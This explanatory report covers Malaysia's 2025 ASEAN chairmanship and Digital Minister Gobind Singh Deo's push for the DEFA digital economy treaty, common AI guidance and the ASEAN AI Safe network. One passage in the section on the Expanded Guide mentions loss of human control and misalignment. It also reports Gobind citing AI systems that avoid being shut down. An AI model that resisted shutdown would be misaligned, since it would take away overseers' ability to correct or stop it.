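# Gobind Singh Deo and ASEAN's digital and AI agenda in Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship

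## What could Gobind Singh Deo and Malaysia decide for ASEAN in 2025?

Gobind Singh Deo, a lawyer and politician, has been Malaysia's Minister of Digital since December 2023. In 2025, when Malaysia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), he pressed for a regional treaty on the digital economy, common guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) and a network for cooperation on AI safety. Member states signed the treaty, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), in November 2026. Their leaders endorsed the network, ASEAN AI Safe, in October 2025, but it had not been formally established by mid-2026.

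Neither Gobind nor Malaysia could decide any of this alone. The ASEAN chair hosts the leaders' summits and steers the agenda for one calendar year, but it cannot overrule other members. Gobind's role was even more limited, because another country ran the meeting of digital ministers and another Malaysian minister ran the economic track.

### The minister and his ministry

Malaysia created its Ministry of Digital in a cabinet reshuffle on 12 December 2023, using the digital functions of the former Ministry of Communications and Digital. Gobind became its first minister. He oversees two departments, one for digital government and one for personal data protection, and five agencies, including CyberSecurity Malaysia and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation. Trade negotiations belong instead to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which mattered a good deal for the digital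 treaty.

Gobind had some experience in the field before he took the job. According to *Gobind Singh Deo*, a short World Economic Forum biography, he practised criminal, constitutional and human rights law before serving as Minister of Communications and Multimedia from 2018 to 2020. His present ministry has since brought in a cybersecurity law and amendments to the data protection law, and set up a National AI Office.

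Gobind was still Digital Minister on 5 December 2026, when he told an audience in Petaling Jaya that Malaysia had to build data centres and computing capacity before it could make full use of AI. He compared the work to building a national electricity grid (Astro Awani, *Pembangunan pusat data penting untuk kuasai teknologi AI*, 2026). He also chairs the Democratic Action Party, a member of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's governing coalition, which was under strain by then. In November he had said that leaders of Barisan Nasional, another party grouping in the Cabinet, should resign if they had lost confidence in Anwar, rather than push to dissolve Parliament (The Star, *No need to pressure PM to dissolve Parliament*, 2026).

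### How ASEAN decides

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Viet Nam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997, and Cambodia in 1999 (ASEAN, 2026). ASEAN had ten members for most of Malaysia's year as chair, until Timor-Leste became the eleventh at the Kuala Lumpur summit in October 2025.

The ASEAN Charter makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. Ministers normally talk until no government objects rather than vote, so a single determined member can delay or weaken a proposal, and the chair's main tools are timing, drafting and persuasion. Superamanian (2026), who heads the digital economy division at the ASEAN Secretariat, noted that all eleven members have their own AI or digital economy strategies and that their AI maturity varies.

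The force of a consensus depends on the kind of text it produces. A declaration records what governments intend to do. It takes political effect once ministers or leaders adopt it, but a government that later does nothing has broken no law. A treaty creates legal obligations, so governments negotiate it clause by clause, sign it and then ratify it at home. Malaysia's year involved both. In an opinion article, ASEAN (2025) described DEFA as set to become the world's first "regionally binding" digital economy agreement, while ASEAN AI Safe rests on a declaration. Plans and masterplans work like declarations. In its database of ASEAN instruments, the Centre for International Law in Singapore lists entry into force as "Not Applicable" for the digital masterplan that ASEAN (2021) adopted.

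### Who held which chair

The chair of the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) rotates separately from the ASEAN chair. Different countries held the two positions in 2025, when Malaysia chaired ASEAN, and in 2024 and 2026.

| Year | ASEAN chair | Digital ministers' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Laos | Singapore |
| 2025 | Malaysia | Thailand (Bangkok, January) |
| 2026 | Philippines | Viet Nam (Hanoi, January) |
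| 2027 | Singapore | Brunei (Bandar Seri Begawan, due in January) |

Gobind therefore went to Bangkok in January 2025 as the head of Malaysia's delegation, with added influence because Malaysia had become ASEAN chair that month. Between the yearly meetings, the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM) prepares and carries out the ministers' decisions.

On the economic side Malaysia did have the chair, but its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, held it rather than Gobind. Tengku Zafrul chaired the ASEAN Economic Community (AEC) Council in Kuala Lumpur on 24 October 2025, according to Brunei's Ministry of Finance and Economy (2025). The council announced DEFA's "substantial conclusion", meaning that negotiators had settled the main issues but had no final text. It also had decisions to make. In *Opening Remarks for the ASEAN Economic Community Council (AECC) Special Session*, Tengku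 Zafrul (2025) told fellow ministers that two critical issues in the negotiations needed their policy guidance. Gobind could argue for the treaty in public and among digital ministers, but the remaining disputes went to economic ministers.

### Priority Economic Deliverables

The ASEAN chair cannot impose decisions on other members, but it can set priorities for the year. It does this through Priority Economic Deliverables, which are economic results that the chair names as goals for its year. Malaysia had eighteen, under MITI's lead. The other members still had to agree to the list, which ASEAN's economic ministers adopted in February 2025, according to press remarks released by MITI (2025). The economic ministers were responsible for only nine of the eighteen, according to the joint statement that ASEAN (2025) issued after their September meeting.

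Rebecca Sta Maria, a former secretary-general of MITI, grouped the chairmanship's deliverables by theme in a presentation. She listed DEFA and ASEAN AI Safe under the theme of a digitally resilient ASEAN, alongside a programme for technology start-ups (Sta Maria, 2025). Two of the three causes Gobind championed were therefore on the chair's formal list, so officials had a deadline and Malaysia had a reason to keep raising them.

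The deliverables are a better guide to the chair's priorities than to its results. Tengku Zafrul's talking points of 24 October 2025, published by MITI (2025), list seven deliverables as fully completed, with five more expected. The same day, he told reporters that Malaysia had finished seventeen of the eighteen, according to The Star's *Malaysia completes 17 of 18 priority economic deliverables for 2025* (2025). The two counts are almost certainly based on different definitions of completion.

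The wording of the goal also mattered for DEFA. Malaysia's deliverable was the substantial conclusion of negotiations, the term ASEAN (2025) used to announce it, rather than a signed treaty, so Malaysia could count the goal as met more than a year before anyone signed. Sta Maria could therefore fairly list DEFA both among the successes and as work in progress.

### Bangkok, January 2025

On the eve of the Bangkok meeting, Gobind's Ministry of Digital set out five areas for Malaysia's ASEAN year in *AI, Cybersecurity and Digital Innovation Key Focus Areas* (2025): AI and data, cybersecurity, "AI cities", government technology, and digital creativity (games, animation and digital arts). The ministry promised nine major events in Malaysia to advance them. Malaysia could decide by itself to host events, but an ASEAN policy needed ten governments to adopt it.

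The digital ministers met on 16 and 17 January under Prasert Jantararuangtong, Thailand's Deputy Prime Minister and digital minister. Online scams dominated the meeting. Prasert said participants had agreed that online fraud and call-centre gangs were urgent problems that needed a collective response, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN members agree to build safe digital environment*. The first three of the fourteen points in ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) concern scams and commit ministers to regional recommendations, enforcement against cross-border crime syndicates, and coordination with online platforms and banking authorities.

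Ministers widened the responsibilities of the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI), which dates from 2024, to cover AI policy, safety, laws, regulations and standards in support of ADGSOM. They also asked other ASEAN bodies to consult ADGSOM before starting AI projects. This changed who coordinates AI work but placed no new duty on any company or government. According to ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2025), ministers also welcomed the Expanded Guide, which adds guidance on generative AI to ASEAN's voluntary AI guidance. They only "noted" the progress of the DEFA negotiations, which means they acknowledged it without making a decision.

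In *ADGMIN 2025* (Ministry of Digital, Malaysia, 2025), a statement his office issued at the close of the meeting, Gobind argued that ASEAN should develop and deploy consistent digital and cybersecurity standards, especially for AI, so that systems built in one country can work with those in another. A company that has to meet ten sets of security and AI requirements bears ten sets of compliance costs, and a public service built to one country's specification may be of little use in a neighbouring country. Gobind also backed closer cooperation against scams and fraud. He wanted DEFA concluded as soon as possible, citing a projection that it would double the value of the region's digital economy to US$2 trillion by 2030.

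The nearest thing to this in the declaration is a promise to promote collaboration on "comprehensive governance standards" for AI and other emerging technologies, with no specific standard or date. Gobind's argument fit the meeting's general direction, but the ministers did not decide how consistent the standards should be, who would write them or whether they would be binding.

His office also announced that the meeting had endorsed five projects for Malaysia to champion in 2025:

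- a declaration establishing ASEAN AI Safe
- a guide to sustainable data centre development
- a framework for cross-border cloud computing
- training for a 5G workforce
- a cybersecurity cooperation strategy for 2026–2030

The evidence for the endorsement comes from Malaysia. Teng (2025), in *Gobind Calls For Unified Cyber Standards*, reported it for Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, based on Gobind's statement. ASEAN AI Safe appears in neither the joint statement nor the declaration. There is no strong reason to doubt the claim, since the digital ministers do approve projects that they don't name in their public statements. But the endorsement only allowed Malaysia to lead the work, and all ASEAN members still had to agree on the content of each project.

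Singapore had set up much of the AI work that Malaysia now hoped to build on. It had established and convened WG-AI while chairing the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting, and the Expanded Guide drew on a Singaporean framework for generative AI. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described this work in *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025), and said that the working group would next look at common safety benchmarks and a regional testing framework. Malaysia's contribution until then had been more in cybersecurity. It was the first coordinator of ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team, and had led work with Singapore on a checklist of norms for how states should behave in cyberspace.

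### Hanoi, January 2026, and the new masterplan

A year later, when the Philippines chaired ASEAN, the digital ministers met in Hanoi under Nguyen Manh Hung, Viet Nam's Minister of Science and Technology. They closed the previous five-year masterplan, under which members had carried out 82 projects, and launched its successor for 2026–2030. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) also lists a new anti-scam guide, guidelines on regulating digital platforms, and 17 projects for the year ahead.

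AI had moved up ASEAN's agenda by the time of the *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), in which ministers called it a new form of "essential infrastructure", comparable to the physical and digital connections that regional integration had depended on so far. They kept the existing WG-AI in the lead on AI policy and safety and gave ASEAN AI Safe, which Malaysia had proposed, a supporting role under it.

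The masterplan has six objectives and eight desired outcomes, ranging from broadband and digital identity to skills. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026), a summary by Japan's trade promotion body, lists most of the AI governance work under the seventh outcome, which joins AI with environmental sustainability. Members are to put ASEAN's AI guidance into practice, strengthen WG-AI and ASEAN AI Safe, write regional guidance on AI risk, and develop ASEAN AI standards in line with global ones. The plan for standards is closer to what Gobind had asked for in Bangkok than anything the ministers agreed there, but he cannot take sole credit for it because Singapore and the working group had been moving in the same direction.

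The plan sets aside 2026 to 2028 for building capacity, common frameworks and pilots, and 2029 and 2030 for extending what works. It gives each action a high, medium or low priority, and leaves room for countries to proceed at different speeds on the medium- and low-priority ones. This flexibility makes consensus easier to reach but somewhat reduces the consistency that Gobind wanted.

Gobind described the Hanoi meeting the next day in a statement that Twentytwo13 published as *Asean Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026). He said the meeting had welcomed the adoption of the data centre guide, one of Malaysia's five projects from Bangkok, but the guide does not appear in the ministers' joint statement. He also said the digital ministers had adopted the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe. According to the joint statement, ASEAN's leaders had adopted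 it at their summit in Kuala Lumpur three months earlier.

### The chairs after Malaysia

The ASEAN chair changes every January, so a priority outlasts the chair that set it only if the next government wants it or a permanent body has taken it over. The two chairs after Malaysia have leaned towards business use of AI. In 2026, the Philippines encouraged micro, small and medium-sized firms to adopt it, and Singapore intends to build on that in 2027. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, set out the plan in a speech in Jakarta in June 2026 (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore will invest in shared regional resources, including language models, governance toolkits and training programmes.

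Teo also promised to strengthen the mechanisms for moving data across borders and to align approaches to AI governance, which is close to Gobind's case for common standards but with a more commercial emphasis. Teo argued that companies need good data from several countries to train reliable models, and that while some restrictions are necessary for privacy and national security, heavy ones make it harder for small firms to expand. Teo was less enthusiastic about "AI sovereignty" in its narrow sense, saying that most countries could not realistically own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, and would do better to make sure they could govern AI and choose their own partners.

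## What happened to the push for a digital economy treaty?

Gobind wanted negotiators to finish DEFA by the end of 2025. They finished in May 2026, and ministers signed the treaty in Manila on 14 November. It is due to take effect around 13 May 2027 and should make business simpler between the countries that choose to move first. Its AI provisions are mostly promises to cooperate. The growth forecast that Gobind attached to the treaty is very unlikely to come true.

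### From the Bangkok call to the signature

Talks on the treaty opened on 3 September 2023, with Thailand as chair. In its framework for the negotiations, ASEAN (2023) assigned them to a committee of e-commerce and digital economy officials, who reported to senior economic officials and economic ministers.

At a meeting in Bangkok on 16 January 2025, Gobind called on ASEAN members to recommit to finalising negotiations on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement by the end of the year, a goal Malaysia set as ASEAN chair, according to The Star's *Malaysia urges fellow Asean members to finalise Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2025). On 24 October, after 14 rounds, the AEC Council announced that the negotiations had substantially concluded.

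By then negotiators had largely settled AI, cybersecurity, online safety, competition policy and the movement of digital workers, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* (2026). The hardest subjects were data flows, personal data protection, digital identity and payments, which took longer because they affect members' existing laws. "Substantial" was a generous description of the text because these subjects, the ones businesses cared about most, were still unresolved.

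The negotiating committee was holding its eighteenth meeting on 9 March 2026, according to The Manila Times' *Asean digital economy agreement nears completion* (2026). On 7 May, ministers meeting in Cebu told senior economic officials to resolve all remaining issues. The officials did so in Manila between 27 and 29 May, as ASEAN (2026) announced the next day. Lawyers then checked the text before the November signing.

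Malaysia met its formal goal, but the negotiations ended five months after Gobind's deadline. The deadline may well have sped up the talks, though Thailand ran them throughout and the Philippines was ASEAN chair when they ended.

The treaty enters into force 180 days after signature (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). That gives 13 May 2027, but the date could slip for some members because their governments have to complete domestic procedures first. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld (2026) in March that the Philippines would have to ratify the treaty. In November 2025, the Japanese trade body JETRO had expected entry into force only in late 2027 or 2028, even if domestic approvals went smoothly, and warned that arguments over data or market access could delay ratification further in countries such as Indonesia and Viet Nam.

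### What would change for a small exporter

ASEAN had not published the treaty text by late July 2026. Analysts writing before then relied on official summaries and the wording of earlier trade agreements, so their accounts of particular clauses are partly predictions.

Suppose a six-person batik workshop in Kelantan, Malaysia, sells 300 scarves to a shop in Surabaya, Indonesia. The owner first needs to know that the shop is a real company. DEFA is meant to help through digital identities for businesses, building on an existing ASEAN project for a common business identification number. She could then check who the buyer is, but not whether the buyer will pay.

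The next problem is that countries differ in whether they legally recognise electronic trade documents, so some sales still need paper, which adds delay and cost. Carmen Chan, a banker at OCBC in Singapore, described this problem in Yeo's *Defa opens Asean opportunities for Singapore SMEs* (2026). The treaty follows a United Nations model law on electronic transferable records, according to JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026). These records include electronic bills of lading, which give the holder the right to collect a shipment. If both countries recognise the electronic version, the owner can send it immediately and may be able to borrow from a bank against it sooner. But each country still needs domestic laws and computer systems that can handle these records, and several don't have them.

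Chan said small firms may not know which exchange rate they will get, when a payment will arrive or whether they will receive the full amount. DEFA aims to make national payment systems work together, which should reduce these uncertainties, but it cannot remove currency risk. JETRO expected payment links to arrive gradually, market by market.

If the owner also sells directly to Indonesian consumers from her own website, she collects names, addresses and purchase histories. Some governments require companies to keep certain data inside the country (data localisation). In its summary *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2026), which Wired-Gov republished, the British trade association techUK expected the treaty to ban only "unnecessary" localisation, so much depends on who decides what is necessary.

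JETRO predicted that DEFA would copy the approach of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade pact that includes ASEAN members. That pact lets a government restrict data for a public policy purpose and judge for itself whether the restriction is necessary. If DEFA works the same way, Indonesia could keep its current rules and the workshop would still have to follow them. Singapore's Deputy Prime Minister, Gan Kim Yong, gave a more hopeful example after the signing, saying that countries that are ready could open data flows in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

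Malaysia already has stronger obligations towards some of its neighbours. Along with Brunei, Singapore and Viet Nam, it belongs to the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement with rules on data flows, localisation and the protection of source code. DEFA's data provisions could therefore add more to Malaysia's dealings with Indonesia or Thailand than to those with Singapore.

DEFA's ban on import duties for digital transmissions seems firmer than its other commitments. If the workshop sells a batik pattern as a digital file, Indonesia may not charge import duty on the transmission. World Trade Organization members had a similar ban, but it expired in March 2026. Ordinary customs rules still apply to the scarves.

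The owner would gain least from the cybersecurity provisions. They strengthen cooperation against online scams and other threats, which could help if a fake buyer defrauds her. But JETRO expected governments to share information and help one another respond to incidents, without having to adopt common security standards. If that is right, the treaty does not set the consistent cybersecurity standards Gobind called for in Bangkok.

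### Does the AI part bind anyone?

DEFA is legally binding and covers AI, but it probably does not impose specific AI rules. When governments designed the negotiations in 2023, they aimed for "regulatory cooperation" on AI, so that standards and regulations could keep up with the technology. JETRO described the resulting provisions as cooperation and the sharing of good practice, with no binding obligations. It thought enforceable standards were unlikely because most members had no AI regulations of their own.

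JETRO was writing before the text was final, but negotiators had largely settled the AI provisions by October 2025, so there is little reason to expect much stronger ones in the signed treaty. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the subjects settled first were generally those where governments could agree on broad principles without affecting sensitive national rules.

If the batik workshop uses a chatbot to answer Indonesian customers, DEFA almost certainly does not require anyone to test, label or audit it. The treaty does give officials an ongoing reason to compare their AI rules, and members could add stricter protocols later. For now, it is meant to complement ASEAN's voluntary AI guides. The data provisions may matter more to AI developers than the AI provisions do because, as Josephine Teo argued, companies need data from several countries to train reliable models.

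Gan said that AI and cybersecurity both needed collective effort, according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN digital economy deal to boost payments, trade and business opportunities* (2026). Promises to cooperate do little to meet the higher standard that some outside analysts set in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026). They argued that the real measure of DEFA's success would be whether members could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI.

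### Ready countries go first

ASEAN's eleven members differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulation and business readiness. DEFA deals with this through a long-standing ASEAN practice called "ASEAN Minus X", in which the members that are ready start a project or take on a commitment and the others, the "X", join later on the same terms. Gan said this would let ASEAN advance without waiting for its slowest member. He hoped to have a few projects ready when the treaty takes effect, and named payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as candidates.

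For the workshop in Kelantan, the benefits depend on which countries join which project. An early payments project would make the Surabaya sale easier if Malaysia and Indonesia both joined. Without Indonesia, the project might help with a sale to Singapore but not with the one to Surabaya. In GovInsider's *ASEAN’s digital economy framework to cement regional integration* (2026), Satvinder Singh, an ASEAN deputy secretary-general, describes DEFA as a move from ad hoc initiatives to a "unified, rules-based digital market". In its first years, DEFA will probably look more like several overlapping groups of countries.

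JETRO expected Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to move quickly and less developed members to need five to ten years. It also warned that exemptions would weaken the binding commitments. Governments may have little recourse against a slow member, because DEFA is likely to rely more on coordination and training than on formal dispute settlement.

Ikumo Isono, a researcher at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, thinks critics put too much weight on binding commitments. In a brief on the significance of DEFA, *ASEANデジタル経済枠組み協定（DEFA）の意義* (磯野, 2026), Isono argues that ASEAN has long integrated through practical projects, with governments catching up as they gain experience. After ASEAN agreed on model contract clauses for transferring data, Singapore issued guidance based on them, which changed how companies handled transfers. Work on the ASEAN Single Window, a system for exchanging customs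 documents, led countries without a national system to build one. Links between national QR-code payment systems began with pairs of countries such as Thailand and Singapore, and ASEAN is now helping to extend them.

These examples are good evidence that flexible arrangements can produce results, though the results may come slowly. Isono acknowledges that the Single Window took a long time to build.

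Isono also wants a work plan for DEFA that sets priorities and deadlines and names who is responsible for each task. ASEAN made such a plan for its 2019 Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which DEFA replaces. That agreement was also binding, so DEFA's main advance is that it covers more subjects, such as digital identity, AI and the movement of digital workers. Gan said officials were already drawing up implementation plans.

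Business groups in Singapore welcomed the treaty but had practical doubts. Kok Ping Soon, who heads the Singapore Business Federation, said the test would be what companies experience, including whether they face less paperwork at borders. Business leaders told Yeo that smaller firms may lack the staff and expertise to turn the provisions into sales. Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, promised to work with other ASEAN governments on practical guides. These would help small firms understand their options, but the firms would still need someone with the time to set up the new systems.

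### Will DEFA double the digital economy?

In his January 2025 interview, Gobind cited the projected doubling from US$1 trillion to US$2 trillion by 2030 and said DEFA could multiply each member's digital economy by four to seven. He added that the gains depended on closer cooperation between members and better regulation within them.

The two figures cannot describe the same comparison, because a treaty that doubles the regional total cannot also make every member's digital economy at least four times larger than it would be without the treaty. The four-to-seven figure makes sense only as growth from an earlier year, which includes growth that would have happened without DEFA.

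The forecast comes from a study that member states commissioned before the talks. The study projected that the digital economy would reach almost US$1 trillion by 2030 on existing trends (Yeo, 2026, *What is Asean’s Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?*). Economic ministers endorsed it on 19 August 2023, two weeks before negotiations began, so its estimate of the treaty's effect could not account for the final exceptions or a start in 2027.

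Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, repeated the US$2 trillion figure the day after ministers signed the agreement. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, also repeated it, but as an upper figure that depended on successful implementation.

A newer estimate is much lower. Google, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain & Company put the region's digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and expect it to pass US$1 trillion by 2035, according to Cepeda. The table shows how fast the digital economy would have to grow from US$368 billion to match each forecast, alongside the recent growth rate of roughly 15% a year that the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports.

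| Path from US$368 billion in 2026 | Growth needed per year | Value in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching US$1 trillion in 2035 | about 12% | about US$570 billion |
| Recent growth continues | 15% | about US$640 billion |
| 2023 study, without DEFA | about 28% | US$1 trillion |
| 2023 study, with DEFA | about 53% | US$2 trillion |

On this measure, the region would miss even the study's figure for a world without DEFA. But some of the gap between the estimates may come from what each one counts. In its public summary of the study, ASEAN (2024) notes that some international organisations define the digital economy broadly and others narrowly, and a broader definition gives a larger total.

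The doubling looks implausible on any definition. If DEFA takes effect in May 2027, it will have a little over three and a half years to make the digital economy twice as large as it would otherwise have been. Growth of 15% a year would have to jump to about 39% as soon as the treaty began and stay there until the end of 2030. A treaty that starts with a few projects among the members that are ready is very unlikely to have that effect.

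Thai trade officials have a more modest forecast. They expect DEFA to raise the value of ASEAN's digital trade by as much as 30% by 2030, according to The Nation's *ASEAN concludes DEFA talks to boost digital trade by 30% by 2030* (2026). Their figure covers only trade, not the whole digital economy, so it does not replace Gobind's, but it is a more believable estimate of what a new agreement could do in its first few years.

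## What does ASEAN's AI guidance ask for, and is voluntary guidance enough?

ASEAN's three main documents on AI are all voluntary. Companies can use the ASEAN AI Guide of February 2024 to judge the risks of a system and decide how closely people should supervise it. The Expanded Guide of January 2025 suggests regional policies on generative AI, and the Responsible AI Roadmap gives governments steps to take by 2030. Gobind can take little credit for any of them, because Singapore led the work on both guides and an American aid contractor produced the roadmap.

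The guidance is a good checklist, but probably not enough to protect people from harmful decisions, because ASEAN has no one to check whether companies follow it. Vietnam has had a binding AI law since March 2026, and Malaysia plans to put one before Parliament in early 2027.

### The 2024 guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) in Singapore on 2 February 2024. It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, recommend or classify rather than generate text or images. It has seven principles:

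- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when a company is using AI and be able to understand how it reached a result.
- **Fairness and equity:** AI should not worsen discrimination.
- **Security and safety:** companies should reduce known risks and protect systems against attack.
- **Human-centricity:** AI should benefit people and not manipulate them.
- **Privacy and data governance:** companies should handle data lawfully and control who can use it.
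- **Accountability and integrity:** people remain answerable for what a system decides.
- **Robustness and reliability:** a system should work consistently and cope with unexpected inputs.

To apply the principles, a company sets up internal oversight, decides how much human involvement an AI system needs, manages the system from data collection to monitoring, and communicates with the people it affects. An annex presents these steps as a questionnaire, which ASEAN adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator.

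The amount of human involvement depends on how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. The company should also consider whether the harm is reversible, whether people can seek redress, and whether a human could realistically intervene. It then chooses one of three levels of involvement.

| Level | Who decides | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person decides, using AI only as advice | Medical diagnosis |
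| Human-over-the-loop | AI acts, but a person monitors it and can step in | A self-driving car with a driver ready to take over |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI acts without human override | Product recommendations |

ASEAN recommends a human in the loop where harm is both likely and severe, and minimal supervision where it is neither. It sets no numerical thresholds, and companies score likelihood and severity themselves.

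### A bank that uses AI to decide loans

Suppose a Malaysian bank wants to use AI to approve or refuse personal loans. It first makes named people responsible for the system and involves its legal, risk and data protection staff. A small lender could use its existing risk committee. The bank also writes down the system's purpose, such as faster decisions, and checks that the benefits justify the costs.

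Next it assesses the harm. A wrong refusal could force someone to close a small business, and a wrong approval could leave a customer with debts they can't repay. A cautious bank would treat this as high risk and have a loan officer make every decision. The officer would need to understand the main factors behind the AI's advice and have time to disagree with it. ASEAN warns of "automation bias", in which people get so used to approving a system's output that they miss its occasional errors.

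Another bank might judge that refusing a small loan does only moderate harm, so it could let the AI decide alone and offer a human review afterwards. Both banks could fairly say they had followed the guide.

The bank's data should represent the people who will apply. If its past borrowers were mostly office workers in Kuala Lumpur, the system may misjudge market traders in Kelantan. The bank should avoid using gender or ethnicity to decide loans, but ASEAN encourages companies to use such characteristics to test results for bias. Leaving ethnicity out of the model isn't enough, because other information, such as the language a customer chooses in the bank's app, may reveal the customer's ethnicity. The bank may therefore need sensitive data to check for bias.

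Before launch, the bank tests the system on data not used for training and compares results across groups. It keeps monitoring the system after launch, because a rise in unemployment could make old repayment patterns a poor guide to new ones. If the bank bought the system, the contract should require the supplier to explain the data, the model and the safeguards.

Finally, the bank tells applicants that it uses AI and gives them a useful explanation. In one of the guide's examples, a person is told that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. Applicants should have a way to correct wrong data and ask a person to review the decision. The bank should also consider letting them opt out of the AI system, taking into account the risk to them and the cost of running a second process.

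A refused applicant cannot enforce any of this under the guide. Their rights depend on Malaysian law and on whatever the bank's regulator requires.

### What the Expanded Guide adds

The 2024 guide named six risks of generative AI and left most of the response for later. The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (2025) keeps the same six:

- convincing mistakes that people may trust because they sound human
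- inaccurate answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential information
- bias carried over from training data

If the bank added a chatbot to explain its loan decisions, for example, the chatbot might invent a reason for a refusal or reveal another customer's details.

The main addition is a set of policies in nine areas. They are for ASEAN as a group, with no recommendations for national governments.

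| Area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree how developers, cloud providers, companies and users share responsibility |
| Data | Pool data in regional languages and coordinate data protection |
| Development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree what developers should disclose |
| Incident reporting | Agree what counts as an AI incident and how to report one |
| Testing | Develop regional benchmarks and choose preferred testing tools |
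| Security | Share information about weaknesses and attacks |
| Content provenance | Share methods for identifying AI-generated content |
| Safety and alignment research | Connect researchers and national AI safety institutes |
| Public good | Collect examples of good use and improve public education |

The testing proposal may be the most valuable, because English-language benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a system works in Khmer or Javanese. Regional benchmarks would help every member, and few members could build a full set alone.

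The Expanded Guide also covers "frontier" risks from more advanced systems. These include help with building weapons, loss of human control, and misalignment, in which autonomous AI pursues goals that harm people. In January 2025, ASEAN reported a broad consensus that existing technology could not escape human control. By October 2026, however, Gobind was citing AI systems that avoid being shut down as a reason for new law.

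### What the roadmap asks of governments

ASEAN's *Responsible AI Roadmap* (2025) starts with a self-assessment. A government scores itself on 40 criteria, ten in each of four areas: laws and institutions, human-centred rules, risk management and operations, and work with outside groups. Each criterion is worth up to three points, for a maximum of 30 per area. A country can be "advanced" in one area and "emerging" in another. The roadmap does not score or rank any member state.

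| Stage | Points in an area | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–10 | Write a national AI strategy, name a lead agency, teach basic digital skills, enforce privacy rules |
| Promising | 11–20 | Give the lead agency power to coordinate, help businesses adopt AI, set up a controlled space for testing it |
| Advanced | 21–30 | Update AI rules, protect groups at particular risk, develop privacy technology, train specialists |

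This advice is practical for a country with no AI agency, which would struggle to run a complex regulatory system. But the timetable is explicitly neither an obligation nor a constraint, so a government could still be at the "emerging" stage in 2030 without breaking any commitment. ASEAN now plans to carry out the roadmap through ASEAN AI Safe, according to Antara's *ASEAN's 2045 vision powered by technology transformation*.

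### Who wrote the documents, and who leads WG-AI?

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) led the development of the 2024 guide in consultation with other member states and companies. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, it also chairs WG-AI, which developed the Expanded Guide.

ASEAN released the Expanded Guide on 17 January 2025, just over two weeks into Malaysia's year as chair. The text describes a 2024 South Korean pilot as still to come, so the drafters wrote at least part of it before Malaysia took over. All the member states, including Malaysia, contributed. The consultancy Accenture advised them, and its own AI programme is one of the guide's four case studies.

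The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the roadmap, and the contractor DAI produced it at the agency's request. Its tables credit another consultancy, Access Partnership. The roadmap describes the generative AI guidelines as "upcoming", so work on it had also begun before the Bangkok meeting. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted* dates the adoption to 5 March 2025. Both documents came out during Malaysia's chairmanship, but neither was a product of it.

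ASEAN set up WG-AI in Phnom Penh in March 2024, as the first guide had recommended. The group writes regional frameworks, studies how AI is used and trains officials, but this work gives it no power over companies or governments. It works with the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and companies including Microsoft and Google. In September 2025, it met in Singapore at the same time as a course for AI policy leaders that it had organised with Google, according to IMDA.

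### The dispute over voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary guidance point to the differences between member states. In its article on the 2024 guide, the US-ASEAN Business Council said the light approach allowed for differences in members' digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs wrote in the National Law Review that guidance struck a "healthy balance" between controlling risks and encouraging innovation in markets where digital technology is still new. Both organisations represent or advise businesses, but regional AI experts consulted for the roadmap made a similar point, saying top-down approaches "seldom deliver results in ASEAN" because members' finances, institutions and politics differ so much.

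This is a strong argument against a single ASEAN AI law, which would be very hard to agree on by consensus anyway. It is weaker against national laws, because each government can choose duties it is able to enforce.

Critics doubt that companies will change much unless they have to. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted in 2024 that ASEAN's guide, unlike the EU's AI Act, has no compliance obligations or enforcement. *From Paper to Practice* (2024), a study from Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, looked at additional measures that would make the guide a better safeguard.

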